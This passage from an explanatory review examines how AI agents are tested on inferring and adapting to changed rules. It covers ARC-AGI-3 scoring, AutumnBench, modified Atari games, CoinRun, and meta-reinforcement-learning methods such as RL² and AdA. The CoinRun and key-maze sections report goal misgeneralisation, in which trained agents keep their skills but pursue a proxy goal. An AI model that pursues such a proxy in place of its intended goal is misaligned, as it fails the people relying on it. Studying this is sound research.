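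In ARC-AGI-3, the private games are therefore deliberately harder than the public ones and share few mechanics with them. The 25 public games show the format. Another 55 are semi-private, and the foundation uses them to test models over the internet, at a small risk of leakage. The competition uses the last 55, which are fully private. Scores on the public games do not count as evidence of progress. To show why, the foundation published a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves.

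The drawback is that a drop in score from public to private games may mean that a system overfitted to the public games, or only that the private games are harder.

### Relative Human Action Efficiency

ARC-AGI-3 scores an agent by how few actions it needs compared with people. The measure is called Relative Human Action Efficiency. For level $l$ of a game, let $a_l$ be the number of actions the agent took and $h_l$ the human baseline. The technical report defines the level score as

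$$s_l = \left[\min\left(\frac{h_l}{a_l},\ 1.15\right)\right]^2$$

An agent scores zero on any level it does not complete. Every turn that sends a move to the game counts as an action, but reasoning and using tools outside the game do not.

If a person needs 20 actions for a level and the agent needs 40, the ratio is 0.5. Squaring it gives the agent a score of 25% for that level. Without squaring, the agent would score 50%, which the designers thought too generous for an agent that wastes half its moves. An agent that took 200 actions would score 1%.

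The game score is a weighted average in which level $l$ has weight $l$, so later levels count for more. In a game with $n$ levels, the weights add up to $W = 1 + 2 + \dots + n$, and an agent that completes the first $k$ levels earns

$$E = \frac{1}{W}\,\min\left(1 + 2 + \dots + k,\ \ s_1 + 2s_2 + \dots + n s_n\right)$$

The first sum in the brackets sets a ceiling that depends only on how many levels the agent completed. The total score is the mean of the game scores. The formula works for any number of levels $n$. The technical report sets $n$ at 5, although its design rules require at least six levels.

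In a game with five levels, the weights add up to 15. An agent that matches people on levels 1 to 3, takes 40 actions on level 4 where people take 20, and never finishes level 5 scores $(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 \times 0.25)/15$, or 47%. Without finishing level 5, it could score at most 10/15, or 67%.

The formula and the text around it give different caps on a level's score. The formula limits the ratio to 1.15 and then squares it, so a level can score up to 132%. The text gives the maximum as 115%, as does ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*. The difference affects an agent that plays four levels far better than people but is slow on the fifth. If people need 20 actions on the fifth level, the agent can take up to 33 and still score 100% for the game under the formula, but only up to 23 under the text.

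To save money, the foundation also stops an agent that has used five times the human number of actions on a level. This can greatly lower its score, because an agent stopped on level 1 cannot attempt later levels. In a five-level game, an agent that needed six times the human number of actions on level 1 and then matched people on the other four would score 94% by the formula, but the cut-off reduces this to zero. The technical report calls the effect negligible because a level completed so slowly would earn less than 4%, but that counts only the score lost on that level.

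### Which human is the baseline

When the test came out, the baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players, according to the news site The Decoder. On 14 April 2026, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026), the foundation replaced this with the median player on each level and raised the cap per level from 100% to 115%. It had found a level on which an unlucky early choice ruled out the shortest route, so the old baseline partly measured luck. Under the old cap, a player who fell short of the baseline on one level could not reach 100%, even after easily beating it on all the others. ARC Prize puts the combined effect of the two changes at about half a percentage point.

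The effect on a single level can be much larger. If the second-best player had needed 16 actions in the example above, the agent would have scored 16% for its 40 actions under the old baseline instead of 25%.

The median covers only people who completed the level, and very few people complete the hard ones. If the number of finishers is even, the baseline is the slower of the middle two, such as the third-fastest of four. In one public game with six levels, the median player of the whole group did not finish the last level. Only 2 of 12 players did, and the slower of them sets the baseline for that level, which carries 29% of the game's weight.

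In *momom2's shortform*, the forum writer momom2 objects that the human baseline may be close to the best possible play in some games and far from it in others. An agent that plays two games equally well could then receive quite different scores, and the squaring enlarges such differences. The foundation estimates the optimal number of actions for a player who already knows a game's rules and goal, so it could also report how far each agent is from that number.

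### What a count of actions cannot distinguish

In the example, the agent might have spent 25 of its 40 actions working out the rules and then walked the shortest route in 15. Or it might have understood the game after 5 actions and then wandered for 35, because it planned badly or was heading for the wrong goal. It scores 25% either way. When an agent never completes a level, as when Opus 4.7 scored zero in the game with the paint container, the score gives even less information about what it learned.

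The harness also affects the score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled with two settings enabled, one of which let it keep its earlier reasoning. The best models scored below 1% in March 2026. By December, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with a special test setup, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

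### Separating learning from the test

In *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) test agents without scoring their exploration. Their test, AutumnBench, has 43 small grid worlds, including simulations of plant growth and variants of board games. The agent first plays in a world without any reward or goal. It can press arrow keys, click on cells, wait, or reset the world to its starting state, and it decides when it has learned enough. It knows what type of question will follow but not the question itself.

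Three types of question follow, one at a time:

- In masked-frame prediction, the agent watches a recording in which part of the picture is hidden towards the end, and picks the missing part of the last frame from six options.
- In change detection, it plays a version of the world in which one rule changes at some point, and names the step at which the change first showed.
- In planning, it receives a target arrangement for part of the grid and has to bring it about, with no resets.

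The planning question states the goal, so a failure there cannot come from failing to infer it. Prediction requires no choice of actions, so it comes closer to testing only the rules the agent has learned. AutumnBench does not penalize exploration, even if an agent needs a thousand actions to learn a world, so it cannot measure the efficiency that is central to ARC-AGI-3.

The strongest model that Warrier and colleagues tested, Claude Opus 4.6 from early 2026, scored 39.9% overall, compared with 90.2% for people. Twenty people attempted each problem, and the human figure uses the score at the 80th percentile rather than the average, because many participants seemed to make little effort. Each model had one attempt per problem.

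Opus 4.6 scored 55.8% on planning, 44.2% on prediction and 19.8% on change detection. The higher planning score doesn't necessarily mean that it planned better than it understood the rules, because the score expected by chance differs between the three tasks. Guessing gets 17% on prediction. On planning, an agent that acted at random for up to 1,000 steps reached the target 39.9% of the time on average, more often than Claude 4 Sonnet (34.9%) or o3 (32.6%). Reaching the target is therefore weak evidence of a plan, and no evidence in the nine worlds where random play always succeeded.

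The floor for change detection follows from its scoring rule. Let $t^*$ be the step at which the change shows and $t$ the agent's answer. An answer of $t^*$ or one step earlier earns full credit, and anything before that earns nothing. A later answer earns

$$\frac{1.377}{1 - \frac{t}{t^*}\, e^{-t/t^*}} - 1.178$$

An agent that answers with twice the correct step number still gets 71% credit. The credit never falls below about 20%, however late the answer is. An agent that played for a long time and always named the last step would get at least that much whenever the change had occurred, so Opus 4.6's score of 19.8% does not show that it could detect changes.

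Warrier and colleagues also tested a program that had the true rules of every world. People outscored it on all three types of question. The program had to handle chance events in 17 of the worlds, and it searched no more than ten steps ahead on planning problems. An agent with a perfect world model can therefore still score poorly if it cannot search far enough ahead to use it.

AutumnBench also measures how thoroughly an agent explored, separately from its score. Each world is a program made of rules that pair a condition with a change, so the researchers could count how many rules fired at least once while an agent was exploring. People triggered 92.5% of them, Claude 4 Sonnet 82.5%, and the other four models between 69% and 78%. Most models tended to score higher in worlds where they had triggered more of the rules, but the correlations were only 0.3 to 0.4. Most of the variation must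 have other causes, and one is that an agent can see a rule fire without recognising it.

This happened in one of Claude 4 Sonnet's logged runs. The world contained a single blue cell that moved by itself. Claude pressed the right arrow, saw the cell go left, and noted that the controls were reversed. It then recorded that the left arrow moved the cell right and that the other three arrows all moved it left. It did not record trying a turn without pressing a key during this phase. When the test began and the recording showed the cell moving while nobody acted, Claude looked for a pattern in the movements. The rule that moved the cell had fired on almost every step of Claude's exploration, so a count of triggered rules would not have revealed the mistake. A test has to score the agent's predictions rule by rule to find it, as the later benchmark MechEval does.

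## Reinforcement-learning policies when the rules change after training

The language models in AutumnBench could explore each world before answering questions about it, but policies trained by reinforcement learning usually get no such opportunity. Training adjusts a network's weights until the policy scores well, and researchers then freeze the weights and test the policy. If a rule changes in between, the policy can succeed only if something it has learned also works under the new rule. DreamerV3 had learned little that still worked when Tang and colleagues moved it from normal Crafter to worlds with changed task dependencies.

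Atari games, the most widely used benchmark in reinforcement learning, offer broader evidence. The best agents have outscored people on all the standard games, but researchers normally test an agent on exactly the game it trained on. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, made small changes to the games after training and measured how much of their skill the agents kept.

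### Editing a game while it runs

The source code of the Atari games is not public, so researchers cannot change a rule by editing the code. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) instead overwrites chosen cells of the console's memory during play, while an emulator runs the original program. The 2025 study uses the same method.

In Freeway, a chicken crosses a busy road. Memory cells 77 to 86 hold the colours of the cars, and setting them all to zero turns every car black. Cells 33 to 43 control how the cars move, and giving them all the same value makes the cars drive side by side.

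Some edits are harder to work out. Pong stores the height of the opponent's paddle in two places, cells 21 and 50. Writing to cell 21 moves the paddle, but writing to cell 50 has no effect because the game replaces the value at the next step.

HackAtari can alter only what a game keeps in memory. It cannot move the ladders in Kangaroo, for example, because they are fixed in the program. Most of its changes freeze, remove or recolour something in the game. By 2025 it offered more than 224 variations of over 33 games.

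### Why the changes make games easier

When a game becomes harder, an agent may score lower only because of the added difficulty, since people would probably score lower too. Blüml and colleagues therefore looked mainly for changes that should leave people's scores the same or raise them. In Freeway, they stopped all the cars, which makes crossing trivial. In Frostbite, where the player jumps between drifting ice floes, they lined up the floes and held them still.

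When an agent fails at such a game, they attribute the failure to shortcut learning. A shortcut is a cue that accompanied success throughout training but did not cause it. A policy that relies on a shortcut can play perfectly until the cue and the actual cause of success no longer occur together.

A change that makes a game easier for people can also remove an agent's main source of points. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo climbs towards her joey while monkeys attack her, and punching a monkey earns points. Trained agents tend to punch monkeys instead of climbing. When Blüml and colleagues removed the monkeys and the falling coconuts, the PPO agent's score dropped from 13,525 to 0. This shows that the agent had not learned to rescue the joey, but not that it had misunderstood how monkeys or ladders work.

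Many of the variations also don't change the rules. Painting a boxer red changes only what the agent observes, and a new maze in Ms. Pac-Man changes only the layout. The frozen opponent in Pong and the stopped cars in Freeway change the games' dynamics, so they are more relevant to rule inference.

### Scores before and after the change

The study covers six algorithms that play from the screen image. DQN, C51, i-DQN and MDQN estimate how much reward each action will lead to. PPO and IMPALA make rewarded actions more likely, and IMPALA gathers experience from many copies of the game at once. Each agent trained for 200 million frames on an original game and then played variations of it with no further training. The study used 32 variations of 17 games, but C51 agents were available for only 12 of the games.

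The table gives some of the results for PPO, IMPALA and the people in the study. Each score is an interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the results so that outlier episodes have little effect. For people, the score is the average of the players' interquartile means. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| Game and change | PPO, original | PPO, changed | IMPALA, original | IMPALA, changed | People, original | People, changed |
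|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent stands still | 18 [14, 19] | −15 [−17, −13] | 9 [7, 11] | 6 [1, 10] | −15 [−18, −10] | −12 [−17, −6] |
| Freeway, cars stopped | 31 [30, 31] | 8 [0, 20] | 33 [33, 33] | 35 [29, 38] | 18 [12, 22] | 36 [32, 39] |
| Frostbite, floes still | 301 [288, 311] | 9 [0, 28] | 281 [262, 299] | 0 [0, 2] | 1,373 [167, 2,834] | 7,540 [1,369, 15,306] |
| Kangaroo, no dangers | 13,525 [12,275, 14,243] | 0 [0, 0] | 6,244 [4,200, 8,181] | 0 [0, 0] | 460 [200, 791] | 2,431 [1,616, 3,414] |
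| Boxing, player painted red | 99 [97, 99] | −1 [−2, 0] | 94 [92, 97] | −3 [−8, 0] | −3 [−5, 0] | −1 [−7, 6] |
| Ms. Pac-Man, new maze | 7,225 [6,684, 7,600] | 357 [291, 438] | 3,652 [3,089, 4,212] | 631 [527, 744] | 997 [518, 1,492] | 674 [305, 1,206] |

To compare games that count points differently, Blüml and colleagues calculate a performance change:

$$PC = \frac{(M_{mod} - R_{mod}) - (M_{orig} - R_{orig})}{|M_{orig} - R_{orig}|}$$

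Here $M$ is the player's score, $R$ is the score of an agent that acts at random, and the subscripts mark the changed and the original game. A random agent scores about −20.6 in both versions of Pong. PPO scored 38.6 points more than the random agent before the change and 5.6 points more after it, so its performance change was −85%, compared with −10% for IMPALA.

Every algorithm did worse on the variations overall, but not on every one. In Breakout, PPO scored 391 in the normal game, 413 when all the blocks were red, and 4 when the paddle and ball were red instead. Moving the shields in Space Invaders one pixel to the right cut DQN's score from 4,173 to 1,314 but left PPO's roughly unchanged. How much a change lowers an agent's score depends on what that agent learned to rely on, which is hard to guess from the size of the change.

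IMPALA performed best of the six. It lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15 games that people also played, but it had started so far above expert human players that its average over the changed games stayed above their level. However, the expert scores come from the original games. In Freeway with stopped cars, IMPALA scored 35, which is higher than the experts' 29.6 in normal Freeway but lower than the 36 that ordinary people scored in the changed game.

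Blüml and colleagues suggest that IMPALA's parallel data collection and smoother updates may have helped, but they did not test these explanations separately. IMPALA's network may also have helped. The main text describes it as more complex than the other agents' networks, although the appendix describes a similar one for PPO.

SCoBots had the smallest overall drop, 20%, and lost less than 30% on 9 of the 15 games. These agents are object-centric, meaning they receive a list of objects with properties such as position instead of raw pixels, and they choose actions with a decision tree. Changes of colour had little effect on object-centric agents in general, as expected if colour plays little part in their input. Most changes to gameplay still hurt their performance badly. A list of objects removes some misleading cues, but an agent can still rely on the wrong object.

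### The opponent's paddle in Pong

Pong shows how that happens. The agent controls the right paddle and has to hit the ball past the computer's paddle on the left. The computer is programmed to move its paddle down when the ball is below it and up when the ball is above it, so the height of that paddle is a good guide to the height of the ball.

An agent learning to play Pong can position its paddle by watching either the ball or the opponent's paddle. Both strategies return the ball and earn the same reward. Techniques that highlight the parts of the image that influence a decision don't show which strategy the agent uses. They highlight the ball and both paddles, which makes the agent appear to understand the game.

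The "lazy enemy" variation separates the two cues. After the opponent returns the ball, HackAtari holds the opponent's paddle still until the agent has hit the ball back. The ball moves as before, so an agent that tracks it has nothing new to learn. DQN's score fell from 19 to −15, MDQN's from 20 to −16 and i-DQN's from 19 to −18, on a scale where losing every point gives −21.

An alternative explanation is that any unfamiliar picture confuses these networks. Each frame of the altered game looks ordinary, with two paddles and a ball, but the combinations of positions are new. Delfosse and colleagues point to earlier work in which hiding the opponent also left agents unable to catch the ball, which is consistent with agents relying on the opponent's paddle. Agents do not inevitably learn this shortcut. IMPALA's score fell only from 9 to 6, and the score of a PPO agent that saw the objects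 with the background masked out fell from 18 to 12.

### How people coped

To check that their simplifications made the games simpler, Blüml and colleagues recruited 160 people online. They kept the data of 128, leaving out those who did not finish, stopped playing or had technical problems. Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played a changed version for 15. The study used 15 games with one variation each, which leaves eight or nine people per game.

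The researchers report that people improved strongly on 11 games and noticeably on two. People did slightly worse in Bank Heist, where the change adds police cars, and clearly worse in the new Ms. Pac-Man maze. The new maze may therefore not be a simplification.

The averages are less certain than they appear. In nine of the 15 games, the confidence intervals for the original and changed versions overlap. The same people played both versions, so comparing each person's two scores could give a clearer result. In Asterix, the change also made the objects worth more, which accounts for some of the rise in people's scores from 1,358 to 20,384. A random player's score also rose, from 219 to 2,063.

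People also started from a much lower level than PPO. In Pong, their score rose from −15 to −12, while PPO's fell from 18 to −15. Their performance change was about +55% and PPO's was −85%, but both ended up losing heavily, and the intervals for their final scores overlapped. The comparison therefore shows that the change did not hurt people, but not that they played the changed game well.

People also faced a different task from the agents. They had 15 minutes to notice the change and adjust, while the agents' weights stayed frozen. They always played the changed version last, after the most practice. The sample instruction page for Freeway includes the line "All cars are stopped", although participants also had to report what they thought the modification was. The human scores are good evidence that most of the changed games are playable, but a poor measure of how fast people infer a rule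 they haven't been told.

### Rewriting the games in 2026

A newer tool, *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026), rebuilds more than 45 Atari games from scratch as open source code, so researchers are no longer limited to changing what a game keeps in memory. They can move Kangaroo's ladders, turn a bonus into a penalty or change gravity in a few lines of code.

PPO trained on 15 of the rebuilt games lost performance on most of the changes when tested without further training, including changes that simplified the game and image swaps that didn't affect gameplay. This extends the earlier result to more kinds of change, but it is not an independent replication because several of the same researchers took part. The experiment included neither IMPALA nor SCoBots, so the two exceptions from 2025 remain unexplained.

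Delfosse and colleagues also warn that some modifications are poor tests of generalisation. If a change alters the goal, the difficulty or the best strategy, a lower score has no clear meaning. They recommend reporting changes to images, dynamics and rewards separately, and separating simplifications from harder variants. The 2025 averages combine several of these types of change.

### CoinRun, where the skill survives and the goal does not

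The Atari scores show that an agent did badly, but not whether it lacked skill or competently did the wrong thing. A well-known experiment with the game CoinRun distinguishes these two failures. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* introduced the game in 2018 to test whether agents cope with new levels. The player starts on the far left, avoids obstacles and enemies, and collects a coin on the far right. The coin is the only source of reward. The paper reports that, with enough training levels, agents learn to play nearly perfectly on all levels.

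Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO on such levels and then put the coin in random places. The agent still jumped over obstacles and dodged enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one it was trained for. In a capability failure, by contrast, the agent dies or gets stuck.

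Only the layout had changed; the rules about actions and the coin's value were the same. The agent still had the same trouble as the Pong players, because going right and getting the coin had earned identical rewards in every training level.

The raw success rate can wrongly suggest partial success. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent collected it in 55.50%, because the coin often lies on the way. The 3.6-point difference may come merely from the trained agent's skill at avoiding lava and monsters.

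Langosco and colleagues also examined the agent's critic, which PPO trains together with the policy to estimate how much reward lies ahead. The critic gave high values to the end of the level whether or not a coin was there, and its estimates peaked just before the end wall. When the researchers made that wall passable, the policy ran through it in all 114 trials that reached it. So the policy had learned to go right and the critic had learned to value the wall, without either learning about the coin.

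Another experiment shows that a cue can mislead an agent even if it doesn't perfectly predict reward during training. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, rewarding it for each chest it opened. Opening a chest used up a key, so collecting keys was nearly always worthwhile. After training, in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to gather all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

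They also propose a formal test. Let $\tau$ be the agent's path through the environment. Goal misgeneralisation has occurred if the reward is low and, on average,

$$p_{agt}(\tau) > p_{dev}(\tau)$$

where $p_{agt}$ is the probability of the path under a mixture of agents that each pursue some goal, and $p_{dev}$ is its probability under a mixture of policies with no goal. In a small grid world, a policy that walked reliably to the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed. One that had memorised a single path and got stuck when its starting point moved had a probability of 0.07. In larger games, the calculation quickly becomes impractical, so researchers mostly have to judge by watching.

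More varied training helps. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. Mazes needed more variety, as an agent trained to find cheese near the upper right corner kept heading for the corner until the cheese was spread over quite a large area during training.

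### Why more training on the same worlds does not help

The *CoinRun* agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, all with the coin in the same place. More training on such levels would not have taught it whether the reward came from the coin or from reaching that place. Ghosh and colleagues extend their garment-guessing game into a general account of this problem.

Ghosh and colleagues treat a test episode as if its environment $\mathcal{M}$ were drawn at random from $P(\mathcal{M} \mid \mathcal{D})$, the probability distribution over possible environments given the training evidence $\mathcal{D}$. The agent is not told which environment was drawn. They call this problem an epistemic POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process), where "epistemic" refers to the agent's lack of knowledge about which environment it is in.

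If the prior over environments is correct, a policy's expected return at test time equals its expected return in this problem:

$$J_{\mathcal{M}^{po}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{M} \sim P(\mathcal{M})}\left[\, J_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi) \mid \mathcal{D} \,\right]$$

Here $J_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi)$ is the return of policy $\pi$ in environment $\mathcal{M}$. Standard training instead looks for the best policy in the training worlds.

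An example with two doors shows why this is a problem. Exactly one door opens in each world, door A in 60% of worlds and door B in the other 40%. During training, the agent learns to recognise each world by its scenery and always picks the right door at once. In a new world it does not recognise the scenery, so its best guess is door A.

A policy that always chooses its best guess keeps trying door A. It succeeds on the first try in 60% of worlds and never succeeds in the remaining 40%. With a limit of 100 tries per episode, it would use 40.6 tries on average.

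An agent without memory does better by choosing at random. If it picks door A with probability $p$, it needs $1/p$ tries on average where A opens and $1/(1-p)$ where B does, so the expected number is

$$E(p) = \frac{0.6}{p} + \frac{0.4}{1-p}$$

The agent's average number of tries is lowest when $p/(1-p) = \sqrt{0.6/0.4}$, which makes $p$ about 0.55. The average is then about 1.98, barely better than tossing a fair coin, which takes exactly 2 tries on average. Ghosh and colleagues derive the same square-root rule for their guessing game.

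An agent with memory tries door A first. If that fails, it infers which kind of world it is in and tries door B. It needs one try in 60% of worlds and two in the rest, so the average is $0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 2 = 1.4$ tries.

Ghosh and colleagues prove that the gap between the policy standard training produces and the best possible policy can be arbitrarily large. Adding a fixed amount of randomness does not reliably close this gap, because an agent should act more randomly where it is less certain. The best policy may even take actions that are not optimal in any single environment, such as peeking through the windows in their zoo example.

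They also show the effect in practice by training PPO on only 50 levels of a maze game and testing it on new ones. As training went on, its test score fell below that of the random policy it started from.

Their remedy, LEEP, trains four policies on different random selections of the training levels and penalises each for departing from a combined policy. The combined policy gives a high probability to any action that at least one of the four makes likely, so where they disagree, it gives several actions a high probability. With 200 training levels, LEEP beat PPO on new levels in three of four games and matched it in the fourth. But its policies have no memory, so LEEP can at best find the equivalent of the 1.98-try solution to the doors.

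The argument depends on the prior, because an agent that gives no weight to worlds in which the Pong opponent stands still has no reason to prepare for them. Ghosh and colleagues' experiments used new levels of familiar games, not new rules. Watching the ball in Pong works whether or not the opponent moves, so a robust policy would have been enough and the agent would not have needed to infer anything during play, whereas no fixed choice of door works in every world.

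### What a frozen policy leaves untested

A test without further training measures what the agent learned before the rule changed. It cannot show whether the agent could learn the new rule with more training. The 2024 experiments are relevant here because Delfosse and colleagues also trained new PPO agents on the changed games, for 10 million frames each. The table gives average scores.

| Game and change | Trained and tested on original | Trained on original, tested on change | Trained and tested on change |
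|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent stands still | 16.0 ± 3.4 | −12.6 ± 2.4 | 18.1 ± 4.4 |
| Boxing, one arm disabled | 90.9 ± 1.5 | 1.9 ± 10.2 | 82.2 ± 9.3 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, new maze | 2,312 ± 465 | 456 ± 260 | 2,228 ± 428 |
| Kangaroo, no dangers | 1,838 ± 650 | 0 ± 0 | 0 ± 0 |
| Donkey Kong, no barrels | 3,480 ± 1,032 | 0 ± 0 | 0 ± 0 |

In the first three games, the algorithm can learn the changed version about as well as the original, so the drop comes from what the frozen policy had learned. But in Kangaroo and Donkey Kong, PPO scored nothing even after training on the change, probably because without monkeys or barrels it never came across a reward to learn from. A score of zero in those games therefore wouldn't show whether an agent had misread the new rules or had understood them but never reached a reward.

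As in the Mars case, training in the changed game differs from inferring its rules during play. The Atari agents could hardly have inferred the rules during play, however clear the evidence, because the network in the 2025 study received four images at a time, spanning about a quarter of a second. When the Pong opponent stood still for the second time, the network's input no longer contained any images of the first time.

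## Training networks to learn new rules during play

An agent can learn a rule during play only if its memory or weights change in response to what it observes, and almost nothing changed in the frozen Atari agents. Researchers have tried two remedies. In meta-reinforcement learning, they train a network with memory on many sets of rules until it uses that memory to identify the current set. In test-time training, they keep updating the weights during the test.

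### Making memory do the learning

In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) trained a recurrent network, which carries a set of numbers called its hidden state from one step to the next. At each step the network receives the state of the environment, its own last action, the reward, and a flag that marks the end of an episode. It plays a series of episodes in each environment, and its hidden state carries over between them, resetting only when the network enters a new environment.

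Training maximises the reward from the whole series. Leaving out discounting, the objective is

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim \rho}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{n} G_i\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $M$ for an environment drawn from the training distribution $\rho$, and $G_i$ for the return of the $i$-th of $n$ episodes.

In the two-door example, suppose door A opens in 60% of worlds and door B in the rest. If each episode allows one try and a series has two episodes, an agent that always chooses A succeeds 1.2 times per series on average. An agent that tries A first and switches to B if A fails succeeds $0.6 \times 2 + 0.4 \times 1 = 1.6$ times. The better strategy depends on the result of the first episode, so training on the total reward pushes the network to store it.

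The review *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a network's weights collect general knowledge slowly over many environments, while its hidden state adapts quickly to the current one. The weights stay fixed at test time.

Duan and colleagues tried this on bandit problems, in which an agent chooses repeatedly among slot-machine arms with unknown chances of paying out. With 5 arms and 10 pulls, their network collected 6.7 rewards on average. Random choice collected 5.0, and the Gittins index, which is optimal for a version of the problem with no fixed end, collected 6.6. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, the network collected 438.9 and the Gittins index 463.7. When they trained the same network to imitate the Gittins index, it did as well as the index, so the network could carry out the better method but reinforcement learning had failed to find it.

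They also generated small environments with random transition tables, so the agent had to learn what each action did in each one. Over 10 episodes, the network beat every hand-designed algorithm they tried, but over 100 episodes, some of those algorithms beat it.

The test problems came from the same distribution as the training problems. That distribution supplies the prior in Bayes' rule, and the agent learns fast partly because it has already learned from training which environments are likely.

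### Alchemy and the failure to infer hidden structure

Rewarding a network for its score over the whole series encourages it to infer the rules, but it may still find an easier way to score. Wang, King and colleagues (2021) built a game, *Alchemy*, that can be used to test which of these a network has done. The player dips stones into potions to make them more valuable, then drops them into a cauldron for points. A hidden "chemistry" determines what each potion does and which stones are worth most. This chemistry stays the same for a series of ten one-minute episodes and then changes.

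Some principles hold in all 167,424 possible chemistries. For example, the red and green potions always have opposite effects, so a player who has seen what red does can predict what green will do.

The designers knew how the game generates chemistries, so they could program an ideal observer, which tracks every chemistry that fits the evidence and searches for the best actions in the current episode. They compared it with two trained agents, IMPALA and VMPO, and with a heuristic that dips a stone into random potions until the stone reaches the highest value.

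| Player | Average score per series |
|---|---|
| Program that is told the chemistry | 288.5 |
| Ideal observer | 284.4 |
| VMPO | 156.2 |
| VMPO, symbolic version of the game | 155.4 |
| Random heuristic | 145.7 |
| IMPALA | 140.2 |

Having to discover the chemistry lowered the ideal observer's score by only about four points. After more than four million series of practice, the trained agents did about as well as dipping stones in potions at random. VMPO scored no better in the symbolic version, which replaces the 3D scene with a list of stones and potions, so poor vision or clumsy movement was not the main cause of the low scores.

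The ideal observer used fewer potions in its last episode than in its first. VMPO did not, even though its random-looking actions had produced enough evidence to identify the chemistry completely or almost completely. Wang and colleagues also wrote two artificial players, one that knew potions come in opposite pairs and one that did not, and VMPO's choices resembled those of the second.

The researchers then gave VMPO information about the hidden chemistry in the symbolic version. It scored much higher when it received a list of the chemistries that still fitted the evidence, and came close to the ideal observer when it received the true chemistry. VMPO could therefore use the hidden structure when told about it, but had not learned to infer it.

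Training VMPO to also predict features of the stones and potions, and the chemistry itself, raised its score in the symbolic version close to the ideal observer's, without any extra information at test time. *A model-based approach to meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2022) later reported significant improvements on the symbolic version with an agent that learned a model and planned with it.

### Copying a learning process

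Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, replaced the reward with imitation. They first ran an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm on many separate tasks and saved everything it did, from its first clumsy attempts to its final skill. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict each next action from the record so far:

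$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{n}\sum_{t} \log P_\theta\left(a_t^{(n)} \mid h_{t-1}^{(n)},\, o_t^{(n)}\right)$$

For task $n$ at step $t$, $a$ is the action that the original algorithm took, $o$ is the observation, and $h$ is the history of observations, actions and rewards. The loss is small when the transformer gives the original algorithm's actions a high probability. Because that algorithm kept improving, predicting its next action means predicting a slightly better policy than the one in the history. At test time, the transformer builds up its own history and improves on the policy in it.

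Two comparisons support this account. A transformer trained only on expert play, which shows no learning, mostly failed to explore or improve. The method also needed a record of two to four episodes to become nearly optimal, because a shorter record shows too little improvement to copy.

In one test, the agent had to find an invisible key and then an invisible door in a dark room. The key and door could be placed in 6,561 combinations of positions, and the agent had trained on fewer than 2,000 of them. It did nearly as well as possible on combinations that were mostly new to it. But moving worked the same way in all of them, so the agent was inferring where things were, not how they behaved.

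A bandit test came closer to testing a shift between training and test problems. The rewards lay mostly under odd-numbered arms in 95% of the training problems and under even-numbered arms in 95% of the test problems. Algorithm Distillation did nearly as well as the hand-designed method it was trained to copy, whereas RL² failed. This is probably because the copied method has no preference for odd arms, while RL² learned one that earned it reward in training. The shift was still incomplete, since a few training problems favoured even arms.

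### AdA and hidden rules in XLand

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, 2023) varied the rules themselves. Its agent, AdA, plays in XLand 2.0, a family of 3D worlds with rules about what happens when objects meet. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both might disappear and a purple cube appear. AdA may be shown a whole rule, shown only part of it, or told only that the rule exists. It always receives its goal in coded form, so it does not have to infer the goal.

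AdA trained on tasks drawn from a pool of 25 billion, playing each for one to six episodes in a row. An automatic curriculum picked tasks at the limit of its abilities. AdA used a transformer as its memory, which could look back up to several thousand steps, and it adapted far less well when a plain recurrent network replaced the transformer.

The team tested AdA on 1,000 new tasks from the training distribution. On more than 80% of them, it did better in its last episode when given more episodes. In one hand-written task, combining the wrong pair of objects leads to a dead end. AdA tried different pairs in the early episodes, then fetched the right pair more directly once it had found it. With eight episodes, it scored nearly as well as a version whose weights had been trained on the test tasks.

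On 30 hand-written tasks, AdA improved over the episodes about as quickly as human players, though the humans complained of lag. People solved a few tasks that AdA could not. One required using an object as a tool to move another, which is extremely rare in XLand.

That failure fits the way the tests were built. Each test task was new, but its rules had the same form as those in training: when certain objects meet a condition, they disappear and others take their place. AdA could work out which rule of this form applied, but the main test did not require it to learn a kind of rule absent from training. More varied training does help with new tasks of the same kind. The Adaptive Agents Team found that training on a pool of 25 billion tasks gave better test scores than training on a pool of 200 million.

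### Rules outside the training family

*A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that adaptation beyond the training tasks improves with larger models, longer training and more diverse experience. Games with new objects, objectives and types of movement remained difficult. Some early progress came from reusing the training games with different starting locations or textures.

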